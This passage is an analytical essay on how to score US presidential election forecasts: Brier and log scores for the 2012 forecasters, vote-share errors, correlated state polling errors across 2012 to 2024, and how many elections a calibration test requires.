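| Contest | Chance Silver gave the winner | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 50% | 0.2500 |
| North Carolina | 74% | 0.0676 |
| Virginia | 79% | 0.0441 |
| Colorado | 80% | 0.0400 |
| Iowa | 84% | 0.0256 |
| New Hampshire | 85% | 0.0225 |
| Ohio | 91% | 0.0081 |
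| Nevada | 93% | 0.0049 |
| Wisconsin | 97% | 0.0009 |
| Arizona, Montana, Michigan, New Mexico and Pennsylvania | 98% or 99% | 0.0011 in total |
| The other 37 | 100% | 0 |
| Total | | 0.4648 |

Silver's squared errors for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., add up to 0.4648, for an average (the Brier score) of 0.0091. Florida accounts for 54% of the total. Silver gave each candidate about a 50% chance there, and a 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whoever wins, so more than half of his score did not depend on who won Florida.

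The 37 contests that Silver called certain add nothing to the total but still count in the division by 51, which is why all the scores look small. Silver's average over the nine close states is 0.052, almost six times his published score.

A coin flip is a very weak baseline, because nobody needed a model to know how California or Utah would vote. A more useful comparison is a person who knows the winners of the 42 safe contests and says 50% for each of the nine close states. That person scores 9 × 0.25 / 51, or 0.044, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.009 for Silver.

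Wang presented the scores on a scale where a coin flip gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1. He scored 0.970 and Silver 0.964, and he called his own result slightly better. Wang's total squared error was 0.076 lower than Silver's, and 0.042 of that difference came from North Carolina, where Wang gave Romney an 84% chance and Silver gave him 74%. If Obama had won North Carolina, Silver would have scored better than Wang.

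### Why Linzer came first

Linzer's total squared error was 0.192, against 0.388 for Wang and 0.465 for Silver. His 60% probability for Florida added 0.157 to his total, while Wang's and Silver's 50% each added 0.25 to theirs. Florida accounts for about half of his lead over Wang and a third of his lead over Silver.

If Romney had won Florida, Linzer's penalty there would have been 0.365 and his Brier score 0.0080. Wang's score would still have been 0.0076, so Wang would have finished first. A switch by fewer than one in 200 Florida voters would have given Romney the state. Linzer had called it a true toss-up and written that a Romney win there would not surprise him.

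The rest of Linzer's lead came from being more confident than the others in states where the favourite won. In Virginia, Colorado, Iowa and New Hampshire together, Silver's penalties total 0.132 and Linzer's less than 0.001. Linzer's total penalty was larger in three safe Republican states than in the eight close states other than Florida. He gave Obama a 14% chance in South Carolina, 8% in Mississippi and 4% in Kansas, probably because his model had so few polls there. Putnam listed Mississippi among the states that nobody had polled in 2012.

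Putnam's averages help separate the effect of the leads from the effect of the standard errors. He published no probabilities, but dividing each of his leads by a standard error and reading the result off a normal curve gives one. With a standard error of about 2.6 points, which Jackman's final figures imply, Putnam's averages score 0.054 over the nine close states, practically the same as Silver's and Jackman's scores. With 1.1 points, which Linzer's Ohio forecast implies, they score 0.023, close to Linzer's score.

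The leads are identical in both calculations, so most of the difference between the best and the fourth-best forecaster came from how much error each allowed for, and very little from better estimates of the vote. Allowing for less error scored better in 2012 because the polling leader won all nine states, but that doesn't show that the smaller allowance was right.

### An objection to the Brier score

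Benjamin Chabot-Hanowell, who ran a blog that analysed fact-checkers' data, argued after the election that forecasters should stop using the Brier score. Drawing on research into weather forecasts, he said the score handles very probable and very improbable events badly, and so works poorly for safe states. He preferred the logarithm of the likelihood, which for a list of state winners is the same as the log score.

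Chabot-Hanowell used Texas as an example. Suppose Obama's true chance there was 1 in 1,000, and one model put it at zero and another at 1 in 400. Obama lost Texas, so the model with zero gets the better Brier score. He thought this was wrong, because the second model at least allowed for an upset.

The example doesn't quite work, because when Obama loses, the log score also favours the model that gave him zero chance. The two rules differ only when he wins. The Brier penalties are then almost equal, at 1 for the first model and 0.995 for the second, while the log penalties are infinite for the first and 6 for the second. The log score is the better rule if it matters whether a forecaster treats a rare event as impossible.

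The choice of scoring rule hardly matters for the 2012 states, since the six forecasters rank in the same order under both rules. It does matter for forecasts of exactly 100%. Branwen entered Wang's chance of an Obama victory as 100%, the figure on Wang's website, and it received a perfect score. Muehlhauser and Branwen pointed out that it would have scored minus infinity if Obama had lost. Wang's later paper gives the probability as 99.2%.

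### Errors in the vote shares

The ranking changes for forecasts of vote shares. The third column gives the errors Muehlhauser and Branwen published, in percentage points. The last column corrects three copying mistakes found by comparing the dataset with Gwern's notes.

| Forecaster | Contests | Error as published | Error with slips corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 51 | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Putnam | 32 | 2.03 | 1.87 |
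| Jackman | 46 | 2.25 | |
| DeSart and Holbrook | 51 | 2.41 | |
| Margin of Error | 51 | 2.43 | |
| Linzer | 50 | 2.53 | |
| Wang and Ferguson | 51 | 2.79 | |
| Repeat of 2008 | 51 | 3.21 | |
| Unskewed Polls | 51 | 7.25 | 3.89 |

The dataset has Silver's Missouri figure in the Mississippi row and Putnam's Maine figure in the Massachusetts row. It also swaps the Delaware and District of Columbia figures from Unskewed Polls, a website that adjusted the polls towards Romney in the belief that they underestimated Republican turnout. The site's forecast was bad, but this typing mistake accounts for nearly half of its published error.

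With the slips corrected, Putnam's error is slightly smaller than Silver's. But Putnam covered only 32 states, leaving out many that had few or no polls and were hard to forecast. Silver's error on those 32 states was 1.49.

Silver's lead in vote-share accuracy is real, but it comes largely from states that were never in doubt. Vote-share error gives Wyoming the same weight as Ohio, and the biggest misses were in safe states. Four states account for half of Linzer's total squared error against the certified two-party vote. His model overstated Obama's share by 6.6 points in Kentucky and 6.5 in West Virginia, and understated it by 6.1 in Hawaii and 5.2 in Alaska. Silver missed by less in all four, probably because his model relied more on each state's voting history and other characteristics when polls were scarce. Wang finished behind every other serious forecaster, and explained that he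 had put very little effort into margins outside the swing states because they mattered little in practice.

The differences between forecasters almost disappear in the swing states alone. A reader of Wang's blog calculated the errors for ten of these states and got 0.64 points for Linzer, 0.65 for Silver, 0.70 for Putnam, 0.75 for Wang and 0.82 for Jackman.

Those figures make some of the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Linzer and Jackman forecast two-party shares, while Silver left a little room for minor candidates, with 49.79% for Obama and 49.77% for Romney in Florida. The comparison measured all of them against Obama's share of the whole vote, which is always lower than his two-party share, by about a point in most of these states. Linzer's forecast for Colorado was 51.2%, which is 0.4 points below the 51.6% in the dataset but 1.5 points below Obama's certified two-party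 share of 52.7%. Using two-party results correctly raises Linzer's error over the nine close states from 0.6 points to 1.0. Over all 50 states it lowers his error slightly, from 2.53 to 2.42, because he had overstated Obama's share in many Republican states.

A gap of a tenth of a point between two forecasters in this ranking is therefore meaningless. The larger gaps, such as Silver's lead over Wang, remain under any reasonable measure.

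### Scoring the electoral vote

Muehlhauser and Branwen also compared predictions of Obama's electoral votes with his actual total of 332. Linzer, Jackman and Putnam predicted it exactly, Silver predicted 313, and Wang predicted 303.

The comparison mixes means, medians and most frequent outcomes. Silver's 313 was the mean of his simulated elections. His most frequent outcome was 332, the same as Linzer's. Jackman's mean was 317.2, but he announced his median, 332, and so got a perfect score. Wang's 303 was his most frequent outcome, and he gave it only a 22% chance of being exactly right.

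Jackman had explained before the vote that the best electoral vote forecast to announce depends on the scoring rule. It is the mean if the penalty grows with the square of the miss, the median if the penalty grows in proportion to the miss, and the most frequent outcome if only an exact hit counts. The mean of 317.2 could not be exactly right, but it hedged against Obama losing Florida. Jackman complained that he had to guess how others would grade him, and he welcomed the researchers who told him in advance that they would use the Brier score.

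In the same post, Jackman corrected his earlier description of his simulations, which had him flipping a separate coin for each state. Each simulated election actually drew Obama's support in all the states together, so the errors in different states were correlated.

Scoring the single probability of an Obama victory is even less informative, because he won and the scores therefore only rank the forecasters by how confident they were in him. Linzer's 99% gets a Brier score of 0.0001, Jackman's 91.4% gets 0.007, Silver's 90.9% gets 0.008 and Intrade's 65.8% gets 0.117.

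### Linzer's review of his own forecasts

Linzer published the tests for his model in October 2012, and Votamatic's *Evaluating the Forecasting Model* reports the results. His forecasts missed the states' vote shares by 2.2 points on average in June and by 1.7 on Election Day. The June forecast was a harder test than the election-eve comparisons, because few people could have matched its accuracy by averaging polls.

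Polls improved the forecasts less than they had in the 2008 test. The historical forecast was already close, the states had moved by similar amounts since 2008, and opinion within each state varied by only 2 or 3 points between May and November, compared with 5 to 10 in 2008.

Linzer's model predicted the right winner in all 50 states on Election Day. Its only mistake during the campaign was briefly favoring Obama in North Carolina in September. On 23 June it listed 12 competitive states, where it predicted the winner would get less than 53% of the two-party vote. The list included eight of the nine close states, all except New Hampshire. It also included Arizona, Indiana, Michigan and Missouri, which the winners carried by 9 or 10 points.

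The ranges did much worse than the point forecasts. A 90% range should contain the result in about 45 of 50 states. Over the summer, Linzer's ranges contained 95% to 100% of the results, so they were too wide. By late October they contained only about 70%, so around 15 states fell outside, three times as many as expected. In his test on 2008, the figure near the end was also under 80%.

Linzer blamed the states with few polls, especially where those polls were badly wrong, as in Hawaii and Tennessee. He thought the ranges for the battleground states were fine and the electoral-vote forecast had not suffered. He was right about the electoral vote, since the winner in Hawaii was clear even without an accurate range.

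Linzer's claim about the battleground states does not hold on the certified count, which was more favourable to Obama than the nearly complete count he used. In Colorado, he gave Obama a 98.3% chance of winning and 51.2% of the two-party vote, which implies a standard error of about 0.6 points on the share. Obama's actual share was 1.5 points higher than the forecast, which is more than two and a half standard errors. The same calculation puts Iowa and New Hampshire more than two standard errors out, and Nevada near the edge of its 90% range. About one of the nine states should have fallen outside its 90% range. The forecasts understated Obama's share in all these states, where he was already the favourite, so the errors did not worsen Linzer's Brier score.

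## What one election can show about the probabilities

The candidate Silver favoured in each state won in 2012. Two days after the vote, the Los Angeles Times' *Number crunchers were right about Obama despite what pundits said* (2012) credited him and the other forecasters with "stunning accuracy". But a perfect record is slightly awkward for a probability forecaster, because one in five favourites given an 80% chance should lose.

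### How many states Silver should have got wrong

To find the number of wrong calls a forecaster should expect, add up the chances that each favourite loses. The probabilities that Gwern collected give Silver this total, starting with Florida and ending with Wisconsin:

0.50 + 0.26 + 0.21 + 0.20 + 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.07 = 1.74

The final 0.07 comes from the five contests where the favourite had a 98% or 99% chance of winning. Silver's figures therefore implied that he would call between one and two states wrong, on average.

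If the states were independent, the chance of getting them all right would be the product of the favourites' chances:

0.50 × 0.74 × 0.79 × 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.85 × 0.91 × 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.93 = 0.128

So a perfect record had about a 13% chance. Without Florida, the chance would have been 26%.

The expected number of misses is 1.74 whether or not errors in different states are related, because it is a sum, but the 13% is a product and is correct only if those errors are independent.

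At the opposite extreme, all the errors are perfectly correlated. A single random number between 0 and 100 then decides every state, and Obama wins those where his chance was higher than the number. Of the states he actually won, he loses only Florida if the number is 60, but Florida, Virginia, Colorado, Iowa and New Hampshire if it is 90. If the number is 10, he also wins North Carolina. Silver gets every state right if the number falls between 26, Obama's chance in North Carolina, and 50, his chance in Florida, which happens 24% of the time.

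| States called wrongly | Independent errors | Perfectly correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 24% |
| One | 32% | 53% |
| Two | 32% | 1% |
| Three | 17% | 6% |
| Four or more | 7% | 16% |

Both columns average 1.74 misses. With an error correlation of 0.75, as in the invented state, the chance of a perfect record is about 23%, nearly the same as with perfect correlation.

When polling errors are correlated across states, the favourites are more likely to win every state and also more likely to lose several at once. A forecaster who allows correctly for shared error will therefore look too cautious in most elections, because the favourites usually win nearly everywhere. The cautious probabilities do better than more confident ones in the occasional year when four or five favourites lose together.

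### Was Silver too cautious?

The morning after the vote, a reader of Wang's *After the storm* (2012) multiplied Silver's state probabilities and got 10.6%. The reader asked whether such an unlikely success meant that Silver's model was too conservative, and Wang answered, "Correct, he is too cautious." Another reader objected that the states were not independent and that Silver's uncertainty allowed for systematic polling error.

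The objection is right, but a simpler problem with Wang's answer is that the same test can be applied to his own forecasts and to the ten close Senate races that he and Silver both forecast.

| Forecaster | States: expected misses | States: actual misses | Senate: expected misses | Senate: actual misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackman | 1.9 | 0 | | |
| Silver | 1.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Wang | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
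| Linzer | 0.8 | 0 | | |

Across both sets of races, Silver's probabilities implied 3.1 misses, and he had two. Wang's implied 3.0, and he had one, Florida. On this evidence, Wang was at least as cautious as Silver. Wang made a similar check in his post on the Brier scores, reasoning that 50 correct calls out of 51 meant his average probability should have been about 0.98. It was 0.97, as was Silver's.

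The clean sweep slightly favours the more confident forecasters. If the states were independent, the actual list of winners was three times as likely under Linzer's probabilities as under Silver's. That is weak evidence, about as strong as seeing a suspected two-headed coin land heads once or twice. It is weaker still if Silver's errors were correlated, because the probability of that list under his forecast then rises from 13% towards 24%.

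The size of the misses is more informative than the list of winners. *Nate Silver performed Much Better than I guessed*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, describes a test that compares each state's margin with Silver's forecast and his standard error. The blogger had been very confident that Silver's probabilities were too close to 50%, and concedes the point in the title. Under this test, Iowa was an ordinary miss. Silver had Obama ahead by 3.2 points with an 84% chance of winning, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. Obama won by 5.8 points, so the forecast missed by 0.8 standard errors.

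### The polls missed in one direction

On the blog The Baseline Scenario, James Kwak compared Silver's forecasts with the results then available. Obama did better than forecast in seven of the nine close states, and by an average of 1.1 points across all nine. In the other 42 contests he beat the forecast in only 23, by an average of 0.4 points.

Kwak suspected that polling firms had underestimated turnout among Obama's supporters, especially in the states where his campaign worked hardest to get people to vote. Readers of Wang's blog offered another explanation, that some firms did not call mobile phones. The election results cannot show which explanation was right, but either would have caused an error shared by many polls.

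Wang concluded that state polls evidently had a systematic error of less than 1%, because the leader in the polls had won everywhere. The certified results do not support this. Obama's margin in the nine close states was on average 2.0 points better than Wang's final medians. The medians were almost exactly right in Ohio and North Carolina and too low for Obama in the other seven.

An error of 2 points did no harm because it helped the candidate who was already ahead. A reader of Wang's post named Joe Allen asked what would have happened if every miss had been the same size in the other direction. The calculation takes the polling average, subtracts the miss, and gives:

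reversed result = 2 × polling lead − actual margin

In Colorado, RealClearPolitics had Obama ahead by 1.5 points and he won by 5.4, an error of 3.9 points. With an error of the same size in the other direction, he would have lost by 2.4.

The table shows the six states whose winner changes under this test with at least one of three polling averages. The RealClearPolitics leads are those Allen quoted, the other leads come from Gwern's data, and the actual margins are certified. Each cell gives Obama's polling lead and then his reversed result, with small differences due to rounding.

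| State (electoral votes) | Actual margin | RealClearPolitics | Putnam | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (29) | +0.9 | 0.0 → −0.9 | +0.2 → −0.6 | 0.0 → −0.9 |
| Virginia (13) | +3.9 | +0.3 → −3.3 | +1.8 → −0.3 | +2.0 → +0.1 |
| Colorado (9) | +5.4 | +1.5 → −2.4 | +1.8 → −1.9 | +2.0 → −1.4 |
| Iowa (6) | +5.8 | +2.4 → −1.0 | +2.6 → −0.7 | +2.0 → −1.8 |
| Nevada (6) | +6.7 | +2.8 → −1.1 | +4.1 → +1.4 | +5.0 → +3.3 |
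| New Hampshire (4) | +5.6 | +2.0 → −1.6 | +3.0 → +0.5 | +2.0 → −1.6 |
| Obama–Romney electoral votes | 332–206 | 265–273 | 275–263 | 284–254 |

Allen listed Florida as tied, although RealClearPolitics had Romney ahead there. Romney takes the state after the reversal either way.

In this test, Romney wins the presidency with the RealClearPolitics averages, while Obama wins with Putnam's or Wang's, though only narrowly with Putnam's. Even with Wang's figures, Virginia is almost tied, and Obama would have had only 271 electoral votes without it. The test leaves the other 42 contests unchanged. Extending it to them with Wang's figures would bring Pennsylvania and Oregon within a point of a tie.

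Another reader replied that RealClearPolitics left out some polls and that Wang's medians held up much better. That is a fair defence of how Wang averaged the polls. It is a weaker defence of his 99.2% probability that Obama would win, because that figure left almost no room for an ordinary polling error to bring the race this close.

Reversing the misses assumes that an error against Obama was as likely as one in his favour, which Wang's data give some reason to doubt. In 2012, as in 2008, the polls tended to understate the leader's margin, reporting on average about 80% of it. Leaders would be safer than they look if polls always erred this way. But the pattern comes largely from safe states, where people who seem undecided often end up voting with the local majority. A leader in a close state is little safer because of it, as the 2016 election showed.

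### The 2016 test

Hillary Clinton led the polls in enough states to win in 2016, and every prominent forecaster made her the favourite, but their probabilities varied widely. *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (2017) lists figures for the morning of the vote, including 91% for *The New York Times*, although the newspaper's final forecast was 85%.

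The last column of the table shows how little error each probability allows for. The figures are based on Wang's Meta-Margin, which put Clinton 1.1 points from a tie in the Electoral College, and on the assumption that errors follow a normal curve. They are approximate because the other forecasters' averages differed somewhat from Wang's.

| Forecast | Clinton's chance | Implied standard error of the national lead |
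|---|---|---|
| Princeton Election Consortium | over 99% | under 0.5 points |
| HuffPost | 98% | 0.5 points |
| *The New York Times* | 85% | 1.1 points |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 2.0 points |

Trump won in 2016, taking Florida, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, all states where FiveThirtyEight had favoured Clinton. Correlated errors occasionally produce five misses in the same direction.

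Wang had made his forecast more confident in two ways. The first was a public change in August to how far his model assumed the national race could drift. The standard deviation had been 6 points, the typical figure for campaigns from 1952 to 2012. Polling margins had varied by only about 3 points since 1996, and 2016 looked just as steady, so the Princeton Election Consortium cut it to 3. With Clinton's Meta-Margin at 5.5 points, her win probability rose from 78% to 92% based on drift alone, and from 86% to 95% in a version that also used a prior. A t-distribution with three degrees of freedom reproduces the 78% and 92% almost exactly, so the change in standard deviation accounts for that whole increase.

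Some readers objected at once, and one feared that Wang was overfitting, or tailoring a model too closely to a small amount of past data. Wang thought the best objection concerned undecided and third-party voters, who made up 20.5% of the electorate in the polls, up from 9.5% in 2012. In earlier years with strong third-party candidates, the standard deviation had ranged from 4 to 14 points. When a reader reminded him of his mistaken adjustment for Kerry in 2004, he joked that after wrong assumptions about the average, he might have "graduated to being wrong about the second moment", which is the spread.

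The August change mattered less by November, because the allowance for drift shrinks as the election approaches. The second source of confidence was the minimum Wang had set for the polls' shared error. In an email to a journalist, later published on the Princeton Election Consortium website, Wang explained that he had set it below 1 point in May and not gone back to it, and that by October it seemed wrong to change the model suddenly. With that minimum, the version based on drift alone gave Clinton a 93% chance, and the version that also used a prior gave her more than 99%.

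Wang estimated that the 2016 polls had a systematic error of about 2 points. He calculated that allowing for an error of at least 2 points would have put Clinton's chance at 68%, close to FiveThirtyEight's figure, and he adopted that minimum for 2020. The same minimum would have brought his 2012 forecast for Obama close to that of Silver, whom he had called too cautious.

Looking back on the 98% forecast in an article for the Center for Politics, the HuffPost forecaster instead concluded that marketing such forecasts to the public was "at best a disservice". She objected partly because people read too much certainty into the numbers.

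Adding correlated errors to a model is not enough if the shared error it allows for is too small. Pierre-Antoine Kremp (pakremp) added them to Linzer's model, and his version still made Clinton a strong favourite.

In the December 2016 slides *Poll aggregation in the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Linzer (2016) noted that Clinton did better than her polls in more Democratic states. Wang had found the same pattern of leaders beating their polls in 2012. In 2016, this pattern did not help Clinton win the states that decided the election.

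A favourite's win does little to distinguish two forecasters, but a single upset can discredit the more confident one. In 2012, Wang gave the eventual winner a 99.2% chance and Silver gave him 90.9%, so the result favoured Wang by a ratio of 1.09 to 1. In 2016, FiveThirtyEight gave the winner 29% and Princeton's headline forecast gave him at most 1%, so the result favoured FiveThirtyEight by at least 29 to 1.

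### The 2020 and 2024 tests

In 2020 FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden an 89% chance of winning, and he won. Three days after the vote, *Presidential Polling Error* (Wang, 2020) found that among the states already called and nearly fully counted, the polls had pointed to the wrong winner only in Florida and North Carolina. Biden later won the remaining close states, including Georgia and Arizona.

The forecast missed only two states in 2020 because Biden led the polls by more than Clinton had. The polls overstated the Democrat's margin by about as much as in 2016. Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than one point each, and without them the Electoral College would have tied at 269. If the polling error had been slightly larger, the forecast would have been seen as a second failure, even though its probabilities would have been exactly the same.

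By 2024 the forecasters had learned to expect polling errors that go the same way in many states. Their models gave Trump and Kamala Harris each about a 50% chance of winning, and seven swing states were close. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) collects what they said before the vote. Silver warned that a normal polling error of about 3 points could let one candidate win all seven. G. Elliott Morris, who then ran FiveThirtyEight, wrote that both candidates were "a normal polling error away from a blowout".

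Trump won all seven swing states in 2024. If each state had been an independent coin flip, the chance of one candidate winning all seven would have been 2 in 128, or 1.6%. If the states were still toss-ups but their polling errors had a correlation of 0.75, the chance would have been about 46%. The election-analysis site Split Ticket (2024) reported that its model had picked only four of the seven winners, but that a sweep had been the most likely outcome in its forecast.

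If the seven states were treated as independent, a 7–0 result would look like strong evidence of a faulty model, because seven independent contests at 50% should split about evenly. However, the models had forecast that a 7–0 result was quite likely.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) gives the most detailed scores for 2024. It compares poll-based models with Kalshi and Polymarket, two betting exchanges whose prices, like Intrade's, can be read as probabilities. The table shows daily Brier scores averaged over the last month before the election, or over the last six days for House districts.

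| Forecaster | Presidency | Seven swing states | House districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.241 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.192 |

Both exchanges scored better on the presidency than the two models, The Economist's and FiveThirtyEight's, which did no better than a permanent forecast of 50%. The models' scores above 0.25 in Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin show that they leaned towards Harris there. Kalshi also scored better than both models in all seven states.

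The 30 days of national forecasts and the seven states are mostly a single result counted repeatedly. Kalshi's price averaged about 57% for Trump and the models' probability about 50%, and Trump won. If Harris had won, Kalshi's score would have been about 0.33, worse than the models', which would still have been about 0.25. The seven states add little, because a polling error that favoured Trump in one favoured him in the rest. Crane and Strumpf note that the daily results are correlated and that the exchanges' prices are not independent of one another.

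Another test of a model is whether betting on its forecasts would have made money. A trader who believed FiveThirtyEight and bet against Kalshi's prices each day would have lost 92 cents per dollar on the presidency and 83 cents in the swing states. The same strategy would have gained 58 cents per dollar on the 24 House districts, where little money was at stake and Kalshi's prices were only days old. These results again depend on which way one set of shared errors went, though the House result shows that the markets did not do better everywhere.

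### How many elections a proper test needs

Probabilities should be judged by calibration, which is how closely the stated chances match how often events happen. Testing calibration requires many events with similar probabilities. Because US presidential elections happen only every four years, collecting enough of them may take decades, according to Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*.

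One group of researchers first compared a pundit who picks the winner by flipping a coin with a forecaster who is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight was from 2008 to 2020. After one election, the forecaster is ahead only if they were right and the pundit was wrong, which has a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5). The pundit has a 12.5% chance of being ahead, and there is a 50% chance that they are tied. The researchers then asked how many elections it would take for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of leading.

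| Forecaster's accuracy | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

Telling two good forecasters apart takes longer than telling a good forecaster from a coin flip. Suppose the favourite has an 89% chance of winning each election, and one forecaster always gives exactly that probability. On the Brier score, that forecaster would need 28 years to beat a rival who always says 50%, 492 years to beat one who always says 80%, and 2,588 years to beat one who always says 85%.

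These calculations assume that the elections are independent and that neither the forecasters' skill nor the country changes, which shortens the estimated time to a verdict. But the calculations also use the strict, conventional 95% threshold, and someone willing to act on weaker evidence could form a view much sooner.

State results seem to offer a way out, because each election has 51 of them. Grimmer and colleagues show why they help so little. If a forecaster predicts N states in each of T elections, and the correctness of any two calls in the same year has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is:

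variance = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

Here σ² is the variance of a single call, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, just as adding polls does not reduce the error they share. Reducing the second term requires data from more elections.

The formula can be turned into an effective number of independent contests per election:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

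If the errors in two states like the invented one have a correlation of 0.75, correct calls in those states have a correlation of about 0.5. Nine such states then provide about as much evidence as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent contests. The nine close states of 2012 were not all alike, but the calculation shows why calling them all correctly proved so little. The other 42 contests add almost no evidence because they were never in doubt.

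The researchers also simulated an election every four years, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth. The true model needed 84 years to show a better state Brier score than The Economist's 2020 forecast, 88 years to beat prices on the betting exchange PredictIt and 56 years to beat FiveThirtyEight's own 2016 forecast. For predictions of the electoral vote, average absolute error did not reliably separate the true model from The Economist's even after 4,000 years.

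Those figures are probably too optimistic even if, as they assume, nothing changes. The simulation used FiveThirtyEight's correlations between states, some of which were oddly low or negative. With higher correlations, each election would provide less information.

One comparison of forecasting schools shows how quickly a record can reverse. In 2008 and 2012, poll-based forecasts of the two-party vote missed by about half a point on average, while the average forecast from fundamentals missed by 1.7. In 2016 and 2020, the poll-based forecasts missed by 1.2 points and the fundamentals average by 0.3. Over all four elections, the average misses were 0.9 for polls and 1.0 for fundamentals. The comparison favors fundamentals a little, because averaging ten or more of those models cancels some of their individual errors, while the poll-based forecasts were scored separately.

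### Scoring margins instead of winners

Gelman replied within days in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (Gelman, 2024). He agreed that accuracy alone cannot rank reasonable forecasts, but thought Grimmer and his co-authors had ignored most of the evidence by looking only at who won. A good model could predict in 1984 that Ronald Reagan would get about 60% of the two-party vote, which a coin flip could not do. Forecasts look hardly better than guesses only because most recent elections have been close.

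Morris, whom Gelman consulted, also wanted forecasters scored on vote shares. He suggested comparing them with a pundit who assumes that each state will vote as it did last time, which is a harder test than comparing them with a coin flip. Grimmer and his co-authors replied that a test against a better-informed pundit would take even longer. They insisted that a reliable link between a model and the vote does not justify the model's probabilities.

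A rough calculation shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose forecasters agree on everything except the standard deviation of the shared error, and that each election provides one observation of that error. The uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from n elections is about 1 / √(2n) of its value. It would then take about two elections to distinguish a true standard deviation of 3 points from an assumed 1 point, but about 60 elections, or 240 years, to distinguish 3 points from 2.5.

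State vote margins can show that a forecaster badly underestimated polling error. In 2012 Linzer predicted every state's winner correctly, but the margins in Colorado and Iowa showed that his ranges there were too narrow. Margins cannot settle whether FiveThirtyEight or The Economist made the better allowance for polling error in 2020. Gelman, who worked on The Economist's model, would not claim that it or anyone else's was the best, because "there's just no way to know".

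In 2012, Linzer had similarly acknowledged on Votamatic that it was "difficult to judge" whether his electoral-vote forecast had the right amount of uncertainty. His 95% range had contained the actual total all year, but many of his state ranges had been too narrow.

Whether a newer model looks more accurate can depend on the election year. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) compares two versions of the model that treats political support like an infection. The newer version was much more accurate in the swing states in 2020, but the two versions had similar errors in each of 2012 and 2016.

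Forecasters can get more data from congressional elections. Morris tested FiftyPlusOne's 2026 model on past House and Senate races, using only information available before each vote. The favourite lost 83 of 2,129 races. In the Senate, no candidate with at least a 65% chance lost, and in the House only eight did.

Those numbers look excellent, and the sample is far larger than the presidential one. But as with Silver's 2012 record, the number of wrong calls doesn't show whether the probabilities were right. If many favourites had chances of 65% to 90%, more than eight of them should have lost, which would make the model too cautious. If nearly all had chances above 95%, eight losses may be about right. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the stated probabilities with how often favourites actually won in each probability band.

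Congressional races also share errors within a year, so 2,129 races over a handful of elections provide much less information than 2,129 independent races would. Morris knew the results while he was designing the model, and Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill at forecasting congressional races carries over to presidential ones. The larger sample still helps with questions about many separate races, such as whether 70% favourites in thinly polled districts win about 70% of the time. But it provides at most one observation of the national polling error per election.
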